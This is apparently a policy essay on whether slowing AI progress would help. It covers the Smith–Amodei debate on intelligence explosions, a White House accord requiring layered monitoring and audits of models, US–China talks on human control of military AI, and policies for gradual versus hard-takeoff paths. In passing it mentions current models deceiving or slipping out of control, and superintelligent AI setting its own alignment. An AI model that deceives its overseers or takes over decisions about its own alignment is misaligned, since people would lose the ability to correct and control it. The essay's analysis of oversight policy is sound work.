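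Smith argues on Noahpinion that slowing AI progress would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because if one is possible at some level of capability, AI will eventually reach that level. Halving the rate of progress would move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could organise one. He also expects alignment research, the effort to make AI act as people intend, to fall behind at once in an explosion, after which superintelligent AI would decide on its own alignment. He accepts that slowing down might help if progress stays steady.

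Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models can already behave badly in ways worth studying.

Smith's example supports this answer more than he acknowledges. If AI will decide its successors' alignment, the most important alignment work is on the system that starts the process, and that work has to happen before the explosion. Moving the date from 2028 to 2030 would more than double the time available from the end of 2026. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and put it into effect would then have time to do so.

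The extra years would be wasted if researchers didn't know what to do with them, or if the important problems appeared only in more capable systems. One country also can't take as many years as it likes. If China is four to seven months behind, a six-week delay by every American company would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the true lead is large enough that this objection is weaker than Amodei believes. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and only some of his reasons depend on China.

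A slowdown costs more and achieves less on a gradual path than in a hard takeoff. If it halved the productivity growth rate, a 2x gain over ten years would become 1.4x, and a 5x gain would become 2.2x. The loss would probably be smaller in the first few years, when firms would still be learning to use the models they already have.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's main requirement as four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results. Trump called the agreement "morally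 binding", but no one can enforce it.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

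These dates will at least show whether the companies keep simple promises. The accord's main weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic's June framework tries to solve this problem by having evaluators assigned instead. A separate government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

### The US–China dialogue

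The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release too, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

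After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a more general appeal from Xi to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

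The military promise is welcome but hard to verify, and it may not cover smaller actions such as breaking into a network. A country could technically keep it by giving an officer a few minutes to approve an AI system's plan. The talks have not ended the rivalry. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days before the meeting, and that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged safety coordination. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

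### Policies for one path or both

Some policies are worth having however fast AI improves, while others are a bet on one path.

| Policy | Gradual growth | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement of AI progress | Shows that the slower path is continuing | Gives the earliest warning |
| Incident reporting | Lets companies learn from each other's failures | Useful only if reports arrive within days |
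| Income support for displaced workers | Helps people while they retrain | Prevents poverty when there are few jobs to find |
| Wage insurance and credits for keeping staff | Useful | Too weak |
| Compulsory waits before AI helps build its successor | Delay benefits for a small gain in safety | Buy time when it is most valuable |
| Public ownership stakes | A modest source of income | A large one, if the government buys early |

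Outside measurement takes few resources compared with the harm from the mistakes it could prevent. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It also compared the company's public risk report from August with confidential data and, according to Chan and Huamani, concluded that the report understated the acceleration. A government that relied on the report would have thought it had more time than it did.

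Reporting deadlines need to be shorter than the ones now under discussion. Fifteen days is reasonable when a model changes little in a month, but near the end of Chan and colleagues' accelerating path, a company might have replaced a failed system before its report on the failure was due.

Compulsory waits are the hardest choice, because they are most useful if Congress passes them before anyone knows whether they are necessary. Congress could reduce the risk of an unnecessary delay by writing the rule now and applying it only after independent evaluators find that AI is doing most of the research at a leading company and that progress is still speeding up. If growth stayed gradual, the wait would never take effect.
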